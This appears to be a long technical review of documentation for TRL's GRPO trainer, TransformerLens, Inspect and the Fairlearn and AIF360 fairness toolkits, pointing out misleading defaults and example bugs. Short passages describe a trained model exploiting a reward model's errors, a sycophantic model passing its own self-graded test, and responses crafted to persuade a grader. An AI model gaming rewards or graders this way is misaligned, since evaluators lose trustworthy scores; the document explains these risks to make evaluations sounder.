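Another of the page's reward functions looks for an answer in a box, the usual way to mark the result in LaTeX, and compares it with the correct one. Its search pattern ends at the first closing brace. If the model answers one half by writing `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, the function extracts `\frac{1`, which doesn't match, and gives the correct answer a reward of zero. The page's tests use only whole numbers, for which the function works.

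### A default without a KL penalty

With beta at 0.0, TRL doesn't load a reference model. Yet the June 2026 page still says in two places that GRPO maximises the advantage while "ensuring that the model remains close to the reference policy", which was true of the default in April 2025. A few paragraphs later, the page states that the KL term is not used by default, so a careful reader can resolve the contradiction. A student who reads only the introduction will wrongly believe that the default training run has this safeguard.

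The explanation of clipping is also confusing. Hugging Face writes that clipping keeps updates from moving too far from the reference policy, but the formula just above that sentence compares the model with the old policy, the version that wrote the current answers. The difference matters over many rounds, because a token that becomes 20% more likely in each of ten rounds ends up about six times as likely as at the start without exceeding the limit in any round. By default, TRL also uses each batch of answers for only one update, so the model and the old policy are the same when TRL computes the loss, and clipping has no effect. Only the small learning rate, a cap on the size of each gradient and the length of the run then limit how far the model moves.

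TRL logs the KL divergence only if beta isn't zero, so a student who trains with beta at zero also can't see how far the model has drifted from the reference model. A beta of 0.001 would restore the measurement with little effect on training, but it would require keeping a second model in memory.

Hugging Face gives several reasons for the change. Recent studies, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, found that GRPO works without the KL term, and leaving it out has become common practice. Training also runs faster and needs less memory without it. The older page warned that a beta of 0.0 might be numerically unstable in long runs. The newer page omits this warning without explanation.

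These reasons are fairly convincing for the task in the quick start. If a program checks the final answer, a correct solution is still correct however far the model has moved from its starting point, so a penalty on that movement would mostly hold back a model that is improving. But checkers can fail. The paper index describes a case in which rewards that depended on length led models to repeat themselves, and the researchers added a separate penalty for repetition.

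The argument is much weaker with a learned reward model. The speed and memory savings remain, but the studies on the page concern reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and the original reason for the penalty applies again. The reward model's scores become less reliable as the model being trained moves further from the answers the reward model learned from. A rising reward could then come from better answers or from errors in the reward model, and the reward curve would look the same in both cases.

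The recipes in the index fit this view. Hugging Face sets beta to 0.03 for RLOO, which comes from a paper on learning from human feedback, and the KL weight to 0.05 for PPO. These values aren't directly comparable with GRPO's beta, because GRPO rescales the rewards. They also show only what researchers and developers chose. A proper test would train with and without the penalty and have people judge the answers. A KL penalty limits how much the language model exploits a bad reward model's errors, but it can't fix them. Someone who runs a short training and reads samples along the way may manage without the penalty.

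`GRPOTrainer` accepts both kinds of reward through the same argument. If a student replaces `accuracy_reward` with the name of a reward model, beta stays at 0.0 without any warning, although that default is better suited to rewards like `accuracy_reward`. The developers could add a warning, or the student could set beta themselves and compare two runs.

### Long and short answers

The `loss_type` setting determines how much each token counts toward the loss. In June 2026, both the list of default values and the setting's description gave the default as `"dapo"`. The choice matters because the original GRPO loss has a length bias, which Hugging Face credits *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) with identifying.

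Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt, one of 10 tokens and one of 100. The original loss averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the two answers, so each token in the short answer gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 and each token in the long one gets 1/2 × 1/100. Token-level normalisation divides by the total number of tokens instead, here 110. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant times the number of answers. With TRL's default maximum length of 256 as the constant, the divisor is 256 × 2 = 512.

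| `loss_type` | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Total for the short answer | Total for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"grpo"` (original) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `"dapo"` (token-level) | 1/110 | 1/110 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| `"dr_grpo"` (constant) | 1/512 | 1/512 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In the original loss, a token in the short answer counts ten times as much as one in the long answer. If both answers are correct, training encourages each token of the short one more strongly. If both are wrong, it discourages each token of the long one less. The model therefore learns to give shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. A researcher who saw wrong answers getting longer might think the model was learning to reason at greater length, when the loss caused this by dividing by answer length.

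Token-level normalisation weights all tokens in the batch equally, but that weight still depends on the length of the other answers. If the second answer had 200 tokens, every weight would fall from 1/110 to 1/210, including those in the short answer. With the constant, they would stay at 1/512. This is why Hugging Face writes, in the section on loss types, that the `"dapo"` loss reduces the bias without removing it. Further down the page, however, its description of the setting presents the loss as introduced to eliminate the bias. A student who reads only that description will think the default has solved the problem.

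In April 2025 the default was `"bnpo"`, which could cause a more serious problem. It divides by the number of tokens in the local batch, the answers that one graphics card processes at a time. If that batch contains a single answer, the divisor is that answer's length. The short answer's tokens get a weight of 1/10 and the long one's 1/100 before TRL averages the two, which brings back the original loss exactly. Hugging Face noted this in the description of the setting, but wrote in the explanation of the method higher up that TRL doesn't divide by the length of the answer, and TRL displayed no warning. Students whose graphics cards have little memory are the most likely to set the batch size to one, so two students could have run the same script on different machines and trained with different losses.

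The current default avoids this by counting tokens across all graphics cards and all the small batches in one update. `"bnpo"` is still available, with the same caveat.

### A loss near zero

With GRPO, the loss doesn't fall as the model learns, contrary to what beginners expect. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a participant explains that with one update per batch the normalised advantages add up to zero, so only the KL term contributes to the logged loss. Even when the loss is zero, the gradient isn't, so the model still learns.

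By the formulas, this is exact only for the original loss. Suppose the short answer from before is correct, with an advantage of 1, and the long one is wrong, with an advantage of −1. In the original loss, they have equal total weight and cancel out. With token-level normalisation, the loss is −(10 − 100)/110, or about 0.82. If the long answer were correct and the short one wrong, the loss would be about −0.82.

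With today's defaults, the logged loss mainly reflects whether the correct answers in a batch are longer or shorter than the wrong ones. A student could easily mistake a fall in the loss for progress. The average reward and a few of the answers are a better guide, but TRL prints the answers only if the user sets `log_completions`. In the v1.0 announcement, the developers acknowledge that people often judge training runs by "vibes". They plan to print warnings that beginners and coding agents can act on, for example when the answers in each group all get nearly the same reward.

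### The "code" and "coding" error

Such a warning would catch a mistake on the GRPO page itself. One example trains a model on mathematics and programming at once, with a separate reward function for each. The dataset labels the programming prompts `"code"`, but the function that scores them checks for something else:

```
{"prompt": "Write a function that returns the sum of two numbers.", "task": "code"}

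if t == "coding":
    works = test_code_solution(prompt, completion)
```

The condition is never true. For a programming prompt the function returns `None`, which means that it doesn't apply. The mathematics function correctly returns `None` too, so no reward function scores the programming answers.

Hugging Face explains that the trainer ignores `None` and uses the functions that do apply, but no function applies here. All the answers in the group most likely get the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from half the dataset. The mathematics half would train normally, so the average reward could still rise and make the run look successful.

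The error is also harder to find because Python looks for a function only when the program calls it. The example leaves the student to write `check_math_solution` and `test_code_solution`, the functions that do the checking. If the student forgets the first, the program crashes, but if they forget the second, it keeps running because it never calls that function.

The error was on the page in April 2025 and was still there in June 2026. Changing one word would fix it. Until then, a teacher could hand out the example as it is and ask students to work out from the log why the model isn't improving at programming. The log would show no meaningful average for the coding reward and no variation in reward for at least half the prompts.

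### The paper index

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* is the most useful part of TRL's documentation for readers who want to connect the software with the research. In November 2025 it was still marked as under construction. By August 2026 it covered dozens of papers, each with a short summary and a block of settings. Many settings have a comment that names the section or table of the paper they come from, so a student can check them.

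The entry for PPO sets the number of passes over each batch to 4 and notes that this is TRL's default, whereas the paper used 10 for simulated robots and 3 for Atari games. The entry for DAPO, the method behind the default loss, lists five components and marks one of them, dynamic sampling, as missing from TRL, so a student who gets weaker results than the paper can start by checking whether that explains the gap.

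Other entries are less complete than they look. The Dr. GRPO block is meant to reproduce the paper's setting, and it selects the `"dr_grpo"` loss. But it leaves reward scaling on, the default, even though the paper recommends against scaling, according to the GRPO page. A student who copies the block removes the length bias but not the difficulty bias.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in two places with different settings. Hugging Face notes that *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify its hyperparameters, so that entry borrows those of DeepSeek-R1, including a clipping limit of 10 and the original GRPO loss. The entry for DeepSeek-R1 follows a later reproduction and sets neither, so a student who uses it today gets the library's defaults, a clipping limit of 0.2 and the `"dapo"` loss. In April 2025 the default loss would have been `"bnpo"`. Any setting that a recipe leaves out can change when the library's defaults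 do, and the KTO entry relies on them most because it recommends the default configuration as a whole.

Batch sizes also need checking. The DAPO entry sets the batch size to 512 answers per graphics card, with each answer up to 20,480 tokens long, because the paper used 512 answers in total. Few students have a card that could hold this batch, and on eight cards the total would be 4,096 answers.

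The index and the GRPO page differ on at least one default. The August index lists a correction to the KL estimate as on by default, but in June the GRPO page listed it as off. Either the developers changed it during the summer or one of the pages is wrong. A student can check the setting by printing the configuration object before training, which shows every value the trainer will use. Saving that printout with the results would also let someone else repeat the experiment after the defaults change.

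## TransformerLens and Inspect: studying and testing language models

After a language model has been post-trained with TRL or another library, researchers can study its internals or test its behavior. They use TransformerLens to see the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They use Inspect to send the model questions and grade its answers.

### Activations and hooks

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each one. In GPT-2 Small, each vector has 768 numbers, and the model's 12 layers read from it in turn and add their results to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits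 into probabilities for the next token.

A model's activations are the intermediate values it computes. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains, common PyTorch versions of language models make it fairly easy to extract the weights but much harder to extract activations. Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. He wanted better open tools for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a model has learned.

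Most work in TransformerLens uses two functions. `run_with_cache` runs the model and saves its activations. `run_with_hooks` lets the student attach a function, called a hook, to an activation. The hook can replace the activation's value while the model runs.

### The main demonstration notebook

Nanda uses GPT-2 Small for most of TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. He first saves the activations for one sentence and plots which tokens each attention head attends to. He then switches off one head in the first layer by setting its values to zero, and the model's loss on the sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45. (The text calls it head 7, but the code switches off head 8.) Zero is only one possible replacement value, just as it is only one possible baseline in Captum. The head may never produce zeros in normal use, so some of the increase could come from putting the model in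 an unusual state.

The next experiment is activation patching, which locates the information a model uses. Nanda compares two prompts. In each, John and Mary go to a store and one of them gives the other some milk, but the sentence stops before the last name:

- Clean: Mary gives the milk, so the next word should be "John"
- Corrupted: John gives the milk, so the next word should be "Mary"

Nanda measures the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary", which is 4.28 on the clean prompt and −2.74 on the corrupted one. He then runs the corrupted prompt again and again, each time copying in the clean residual stream at one layer and one token. The score for each copy is:

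```
(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)
```

A score of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The prompts differ only in the name of the person giving the milk. The information stays at that name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token, where the model uses it to predict the next token. This is much stronger evidence than an attention plot, because Nanda changed the activation and observed the effect. It still comes from a single pair of sentences, so a student should repeat it with other names.

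Nanda also looks for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. He generates 50 random tokens and repeats them. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token 49 places back, which followed the current token the first time it appeared. Head 5 in layer 5 does this very strongly. Random tokens make this a good test, since the model can't predict them from its knowledge of English.

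By default, TransformerLens adds a special token to the start of each text, which affects all of these experiments. It does this because attention heads often attend to the first position when they are otherwise inactive. On a similar sentence about Claire and Mary, the logit difference is 6.75 with this token and 2.78 without it. Nanda adds that "Claire" is two tokens here, because it opens the sentence with no space before it, and that this probably also makes the task harder for the model.

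### Folding and centring

For years, TransformerLens also changed a model's weights when loading it. The reason is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. For a vector x with learned weights w and b, LayerNorm computes:

```
x1 = x − mean(x)
x2 = x1 / sqrt( mean(x1²) )
output = x2 · w + b
```

Because the last line and the next layer both multiply and add, TransformerLens folds w and b into that layer's weights. Suppose a normalised value is 2, w is 3, b is 1 and the next weight is 5. The original model computes (2 × 3 + 1) × 5 = 35. After folding, the next weight is 15 and its bias is 5, so the result is still 2 × 15 + 5 = 35.

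The library also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that their output has a mean of zero. This is safe because LayerNorm always subtracts the mean first. For example, the vectors (4, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1) give the same result after LayerNorm, although the first is much longer. TransformerLens' *Further Comments* derives these steps and includes an unusually frank aside in its explanation of centring: "Why is removing this dimension useful? I have no idea!"

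Finally, TransformerLens centres the unembedding matrix, which makes the average logit zero. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the effect could look like this:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before centring | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logits after centring | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probabilities in both cases | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Subtracting 1 from every logit divides each term and the total by e, so the probabilities stay the same. But the printed logits change. Token B's logit falls from 1 to 0, and a student might think this means there is no evidence for the token, although its probability is still 24.5%. Centring also leaves the difference between any two logits unchanged, so the John and Mary experiment gives the same result with or without it.

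### Which analyses need the processing

Centring is most useful for direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the parts of the model that contributed to it. Suppose one head adds (3, 3, 3) to the logits of the three tokens and another adds (1, 0, −1). The first head has no effect on the probabilities because it raises every logit equally, but before centring it looks three times as important as the second for token A. After centring, the first head's contribution is (0, 0, 0).

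The student usually finds these contributions by multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix. With raw weights, that calculation leaves out the last LayerNorm's w, which the model stores separately. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict at that point, has the same problem. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* gives advice on when to use the processing, which the table below combines with the results above:

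| Analysis | Processed weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, direct logit attribution | Yes | Raw weights give wrong attributions |
| Length of the residual stream | Yes | Centring removes a part that the model ignores |
| Probabilities, loss, difference between two logits | Either | The processing doesn't change them |
| Comparing logits with Hugging Face's version | No | Centring shifts the logits |

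TransformerLens's weight processing is unsuitable for some other tools. The Tuned Lens package, which shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer, applies the last LayerNorm itself. Users following its tutorial turn off folding, because the LayerNorm's scale weights, w, would otherwise be applied twice. The sample code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* turns off both folding and the centring of the unembedding matrix before comparing a modified GPT-2's logits with those from the original software.

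Folding is mathematically exact, but computers round numbers. This can matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different subnetwork and change the output noticeably, so TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends raw weights for these models.

Folding also can't remove the division in the second line of LayerNorm, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Processed weights make an attribution easier to read, but a student measuring what a head contributes still has to choose whether to hold the divisor fixed or recompute it with the head's output removed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* notes that methods that differ in this way are equivalent only in models without LayerNorm.

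The notebook covers folding in a section marked "For the Curious", which is easy to skip. Nanda also writes there that the processing doesn't change the weights. It does change them, but the model's computation stays the same.

That section is useful, though, because it shows that folding the last LayerNorm into GPT-2's unembedding creates a bias that the unembedding doesn't otherwise have. The bias favours common tokens, and it adds 1.3 more to the logit for "John" than to the logit for "Mary" whatever the prompt is. All else being equal, that makes "John" 3.7 times as likely. Subtracting this difference from the earlier results leaves 2.98 on the clean prompt and −4.03 on the corrupted one. Without the bias, the model's preference for Mary is stronger than its preference for John, the reverse of what the earlier results suggested. The patching scores don't change, because the bias cancels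 out of the formula.

### Raw weights in version 3

TransformerLens changed the default in April 2026. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, introduces a new loader called `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the raw weights. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. A student who wants the old processing has to add a line:

```
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
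bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

Larson's reasons have more to do with maintenance than with teaching. The old library reimplemented each model family, so adding one took a lot of work, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs. The new loader wraps Hugging Face's own code and supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Keeping the raw weights lets students check that the wrapped model gives the same logits as the original.

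This seems like a good default for correctness, but it makes the older teaching material harder to use. The old loader still works in version 3 and still processes the weights, so two students with the same version of the library can get different logits. The TransformerLens README explains the difference just below its quick start. It also links to the demonstration notebook, which used the old loader in January 2026. A student who loads GPT-2 with the quick start and then copies the notebook's code for the John and Mary bias won't find that bias, because the raw model doesn't have one.

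The documentation is also inconsistent about activation names. According to the migration guide, old names such as `hook_resid_pre` still work with the new loader, but the compatibility page lists that name as available only after the extra line. Students who need the old names but want raw weights can pass `no_processing=True`. They should also avoid running the extra line twice, which is easy to do in a notebook, because the line changes the weights and the only way to undo the change is to reload the model.

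### Dataset, solver and scorer

Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and Meridian Labs. A student can use it without knowing anything about a model's activations. An evaluation has three parts, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* introduces with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the imports and column names, the example is:

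```
Task(
    dataset=hf_dataset("codelion/SimpleQA-Verified", split="train"),
    solver=generate(),
    scorer=model_graded_qa(),
)
```

The dataset supplies each question and its correct answer. The solver gets a response from the model. In this example, it only sends the question, but a solver can also be an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer grades the response. SimpleQA's answers are free text, so the example uses a language model to compare each response with the correct answer.

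An earlier version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* page used stories that test whether a model can follow people's false beliefs. In one of them, Noah leaves, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver had the model reason, answer and then criticise its own answer. The old example showed more of what a solver can do, but the new one is easier to follow.

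A simple text check is sometimes a better scorer than a model. Inspect's `includes()` checks whether the target text appears in the response. It needs no model calls and gives the same result every time, which suits a task such as finding a hidden password. It would do badly on the stories, since a response that named both the bucket and the pantry would pass.

### Which model grades the answers

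The introductory command names only one model:

```
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

GPT-6 Luna therefore answers the questions and grades its own answers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, Inspect uses the grader named in the scorer, or else the model assigned to the grader role when the evaluation starts. If the user has named neither, Inspect uses the model under test. This was already the default in the institute's 2024 documentation. It was probably chosen for convenience, because a beginner then needs access to only one model.

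The introduction states that a model does the grading but doesn't identify the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* is better because its first example states the default grader, and the example's command selects a different one with `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro`. The packaged version of the benchmark, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, also has a separate setting for the grader.

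The problem returns later in the tutorial. One example runs three tasks on two models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without naming a grader. In the security task, each model grades itself. In the mathematics task, each model judges whether its own answer is equivalent to the correct one. That scorer always calls the model under test, so the `grader` setting wouldn't change who does the grading. Only the multiple-choice task gives both models the same grader, because ordinary code checks the letter they chose.

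Self-grading is probably riskier when the grader has no correct answer to compare with. Given the correct answer, a model that doesn't know the capital of Australia can still see that "Sydney" doesn't match "Canberra". *Model Grading* has an example that tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, in which the grader sees only the question and the response. The code doesn't specify a grader, so by default the model being tested grades itself. A model that accepted the user's mistake when answering could easily accept it again when grading, and would then pass the test because of the fault the test was meant to find.

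The page gives no estimate of how much self-grading changes a score, but an example shows how it could distort a comparison. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each grades its own answers. Both accept all their correct answers, but one also accepts 5% of its wrong answers and the other accepts 30%. Their scores would be 62% and 72%. The standard error of each score would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap would look conclusive even though the models are equally accurate. Adding more questions would reduce the standard error but not the gap.

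Students can check for this by grading the same saved answers with a second model and reading the cases where the two graders disagree. They should also read a few where the graders agree, since both could make the same mistake. For later runs, `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` stops the evaluation if nobody has named a grader. That would arguably be a better default for teaching, because students would have to choose a grader themselves.

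Grades can also go wrong if a response contains text meant to persuade the grader to pass it. Inspect's standard prompts protect against this by using a random code, which the model under test can't know in advance, to mark the start and end of the response. The sycophancy example's custom prompt uses the older, weaker markers, although the same page recommends the random code for custom prompts.

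If Inspect can't find a grade in what the grader wrote, it leaves that question out of the accuracy calculation. Suppose this happens for ten of 100 questions, and 63 of the other 90 answers are correct. The reported accuracy is 63/90, or 70%, but it would be 63% if the ten ungraded answers were wrong. A student should check how many questions Inspect scored in each result before comparing two results.

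### What a single run can show

Inspect asks each question once by default and reports the accuracy with a standard error. For n questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is approximately:

```
sqrt( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

The tutorial suggests limiting runs to 50 questions during development. If a model gets 35 of 50 right, its accuracy is 70% with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 83%. Fifty questions are enough to check that the code works, but not to rank two similar models.

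The standard error describes how much the accuracy might vary with a different random sample of similar questions. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same answers again. For example, one model might always get the same 70 of 100 questions right, while another has a 70% chance on every question. After one run, both have an accuracy of about 70% and a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the student sets `epochs=10`, Inspect asks each question ten times and averages the results for each question. The consistent model's standard error stays at 4.6 points, while the other's falls to about 1.4. Repeating the questions reduces the randomness in the answers, but only new questions can show how the consistent model would do on the rest of the subject.

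The grader also adds some randomness because, by default, it uses the model provider's settings, which often allow varied output. A borderline answer may pass in one run and fail in the next. The UK AI Security Institute recommends setting the grader's temperature to 0 where possible and checking how grades vary over several epochs. For GPT-6 Luna, the student must also turn off reasoning, because Inspect otherwise ignores the temperature. Even then, regrading the same answers may not give exactly the same result, because the random code in the standard prompt changes each time.

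To compare two models, a student should look at the individual questions as well as the two totals. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the other gets 76. If they differ on only ten questions, and the better model is right on eight of those, the standard error of the six-point gap is 3.1 points. If they differ on 34, split 20 to 14, the standard error is 5.8 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Inspect's summary gives each model's standard error separately, which doesn't distinguish these cases. The `samples_df` function returns one row per question, so the student can count the disagreements.

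Agent tasks need one more check, because a single run may include several attempts. In the introduction's hacking exercise, the model may submit up to three answers. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the model would succeed 78% of the time. A student who reports that figure should add that it allows three attempts, since in real use there may be nobody to tell the model that its first answer was wrong.

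## Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360: measuring fairness

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) split a model's results by group, such as women and men, whereas Inspect's summary gives one accuracy for all the questions in a test. Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, while AIF360 comes from IBM. Both also include mitigation algorithms, which adjust the data, the training or the predictions to bring the groups' results closer together.

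### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group, for example for a loan. Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome. Among those who would repay, the model must approve the same share of each group, and the same goes for those who wouldn't repay. With ŷ for the model's prediction and y for the true outcome, the conditions are:

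```
Demographic parity:   P(ŷ=1 | A) = P(ŷ=1 | B)

Equalised odds:       P(ŷ=1 | A, y=1) = P(ŷ=1 | B, y=1)
                      P(ŷ=1 | A, y=0) = P(ŷ=1 | B, y=0)
```

The second line is the true positive rate and the third is the false positive rate. Suppose a bank tests two models on 100 past borrowers from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid / did not repay | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 |
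| Model 1 approves, of those who repaid | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Model 1 approves, of those who did not | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Model 1 approves in total | 50% | 32% |
| Model 2 approves, of those who repaid | 40 (80%) | 18 (90%) |
| Model 2 approves, of those who did not | 10 (20%) | 32 (40%) |
| Model 2 approves in total | 50% | 50% |

Model 1 satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 18 percentage points. Model 2 satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds. It approves 18 more people in group B than Model 1 does, and 16 of them did not repay. Whether that helps group B depends on facts outside the table, such as what happens to a borrower who defaults, or whether the bank was already charging group B more interest.

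The conflict isn't peculiar to these numbers. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by:

```
(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in repayment rates)
```

For model 1, this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The product is zero only if the groups repay equally often or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make the model useless.

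Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* wrongly describes equalised odds as stricter than demographic parity, as if a model that met the first would also meet the second, but model 1 meets only the first. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* correctly explains that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy both. It adds that mathematics can't settle the conflict, because the conflict comes from different ideas of what is fair.

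Fairlearn's function for equalised odds computes the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, and returns the larger one. For model 2 it would return 0.2, and the student would have to look further to see that the problem is false positives. In the Fairlearn example, which has 18 people in three groups, the function returns 1.0, the worst possible value. This is the gap in false positive rates, which are calculated from two people in one group and one person in another. Elsewhere on the page the developers warn about small samples, but they don't repeat the warning beside this result.

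### How the two toolkits begin

Fairlearn offers learning resources on a system's social context alongside its code, according to three of its maintainers (Jalali, Lutz and Madaio, 2023). The user guide defines unfairness by the harm a system does to people, whatever the cause or intent. Allocation harms withhold opportunities or resources, as when a hiring system passes over qualified women. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people, as when face recognition fails more often on dark skin.

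The guide then turns to construct validity, or whether the data measure what they are meant to measure. This material comes from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019). The guide lists seven kinds of validity before it gives any formula for fairness. Many students will probably skim the list, but a small calculation would show them why it matters.

Suppose 30 of 100 people in each group commit another crime, but police rearrest 24 of the 30 in group A and only 15 of the 30 in group B. A perfect model flags exactly the 30 people in each group who reoffend. A student who uses rearrest as the true outcome will count 6 of the 76 people not rearrested in group A as false positives, or 8%, and 15 of the 85 in group B, or 18%. The perfect model fails equalised odds because the police records miss more reoffenders in group B.

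Fairlearn states this assumption for equalised odds, and a different one for demographic parity. The developers say equal selection rates make sense if the data misrepresent the world or accurately represent an unjust one. If neither is true, demographic parity may not be a meaningful measure of fairness. The guide also covers five "traps" from Selbst and colleagues, such as the portability trap, in which someone reuses a model in a setting it wasn't designed for. KubeDojo's *Fairness & Bias Auditing*, an online course module, follows Fairlearn's guide because the guide starts with the impact on people.

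The code has changed more than the concepts. Fairlearn's *Get Started* recommends the user guide to newcomers and says the examples are for people "already intimately familiar with fairness in ML". *Quickstart*, an older version, has the same warning. It uses census data and demographic parity, and checks the result on the same data used to train the model.

The current example predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and checks the result on patients kept out of training. It uses equalised odds because both kinds of error matter, and it weights a missed readmission nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Without a fairness constraint, this weighting would mean referring every patient whose risk is at least 10%.

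After the mitigation, however, the code prints only each group's accuracy, which ranges from 48% to 56%. Equal accuracy doesn't show that equalised odds holds, because a model could be equally accurate for two groups while making only false alarms for one and only misses for the other. The differences in accuracy may also be partly chance. The data include only 641 Asian patients, and if a quarter of them are in the test set, the model's accuracy for them has a standard error of about four percentage points. A student should print each group's size and both of its error rates.

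AIF360 introduces fairness through demonstrations. It launched with three tutorials, on credit scoring, medical expenditure and classifying faces by gender. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* says the toolkit stands out for its focus on mitigation rather than metrics alone. In the toolkit's paper, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), Bellamy, Dey and colleagues say they want to help move fairness algorithms from research into industry.

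A copy of the AI Fairness 360 examples page recommends starting with the credit scoring tutorial. The tutorial covers one metric, the mean difference, and one mitigation algorithm, which edits the training data. The mean difference measures demographic parity. In the loan table, it would be 20% − 50% = −30 percentage points before any model was trained. Reducing this gap makes sense under the assumptions set out in Fairlearn's documentation, but a student who goes straight from measuring the gap to applying the algorithm may never ask whether those assumptions hold.

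IBM acknowledges that choosing among so many metrics and algorithms may confuse users, and it points them to conceptual guidance. It also has an interactive introduction for beginners. But readers have to go and find this guidance, and the GitHub README describes both the tutorials and the demos as showing working code.

Fairlearn is also more actively developed than AIF360. The piwheels page *fairlearn* dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. When the AIF360 repository was almost eight years old, an ecosyste.ms record showed 210 open issues and no changes for more than a year, so AIF360's teaching material has probably stayed much the same.

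### The four-fifths rule

Many tutorials use demographic parity as a pass/fail test. They divide the lowest group's selection rate by the highest and call the model fair if the result is at least 0.8. In the loan example, model 1 fails with a ratio of 0.64 and model 2 passes with a ratio of 1.

The 0.8 threshold comes from US federal guidance on hiring. Fairlearn's developers explain that a lower ratio can be initial evidence of illegal discrimination, but someone still has to show a causal link, and a court examines the details of the case. A company can also break the law with a ratio above 0.8. The developers say the rule has no validity outside US employment law, and they call its use as a general test of fairness "indefensible".

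They are right that the number doesn't transfer well, even as arithmetic. If a bank approves 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the bank passes, but it rejects the second group five times as often, 20% against 4%. When groups are small, a single decision can also change the ratio a lot. If a company hires 12 of 20 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.83.

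Some commercial tutorials apply the 80% rule outside employment. Superwise's *A gentle introduction to ML fairness metrics* calls it the industry standard in an example about loans to people with high and low incomes, although the rule covers employment decisions and groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring models, gives the 80% threshold without limiting it to employment and describes disparate impact as the only legal metric available. A student could easily conclude that any model with a ratio above 0.8 is lawful.

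### What the sample datasets teach

Tutorial writers often choose a familiar dataset because they don't have to explain it. That can be a mistake in a fairness tutorial, because much of what the student needs to learn is where the data came from.

Adult has 48,842 rows of US census survey data from 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the features include age, sex and race. SHAP's introductory tutorial also uses the dataset, as did a November 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Use Azure Machine Learning with the Fairlearn open-source package*. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

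Their main objection is to the $50,000 threshold. In 1994, it was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicted an income below the threshold for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time. A standard logistic regression improves on always making that prediction by only about four percentage points for women, compared with nine for everyone, so its higher accuracy for women (92.7%, against 85% overall) makes it look better for them than it is.

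Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with the original incomes and tried thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, which is close to the median income, than near $50,000. One of the three methods they tested uses the same approach as the algorithm in Fairlearn's older quick start. A student who ran that quick start would have learned that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, partly because the dataset's threshold was set at $50,000.

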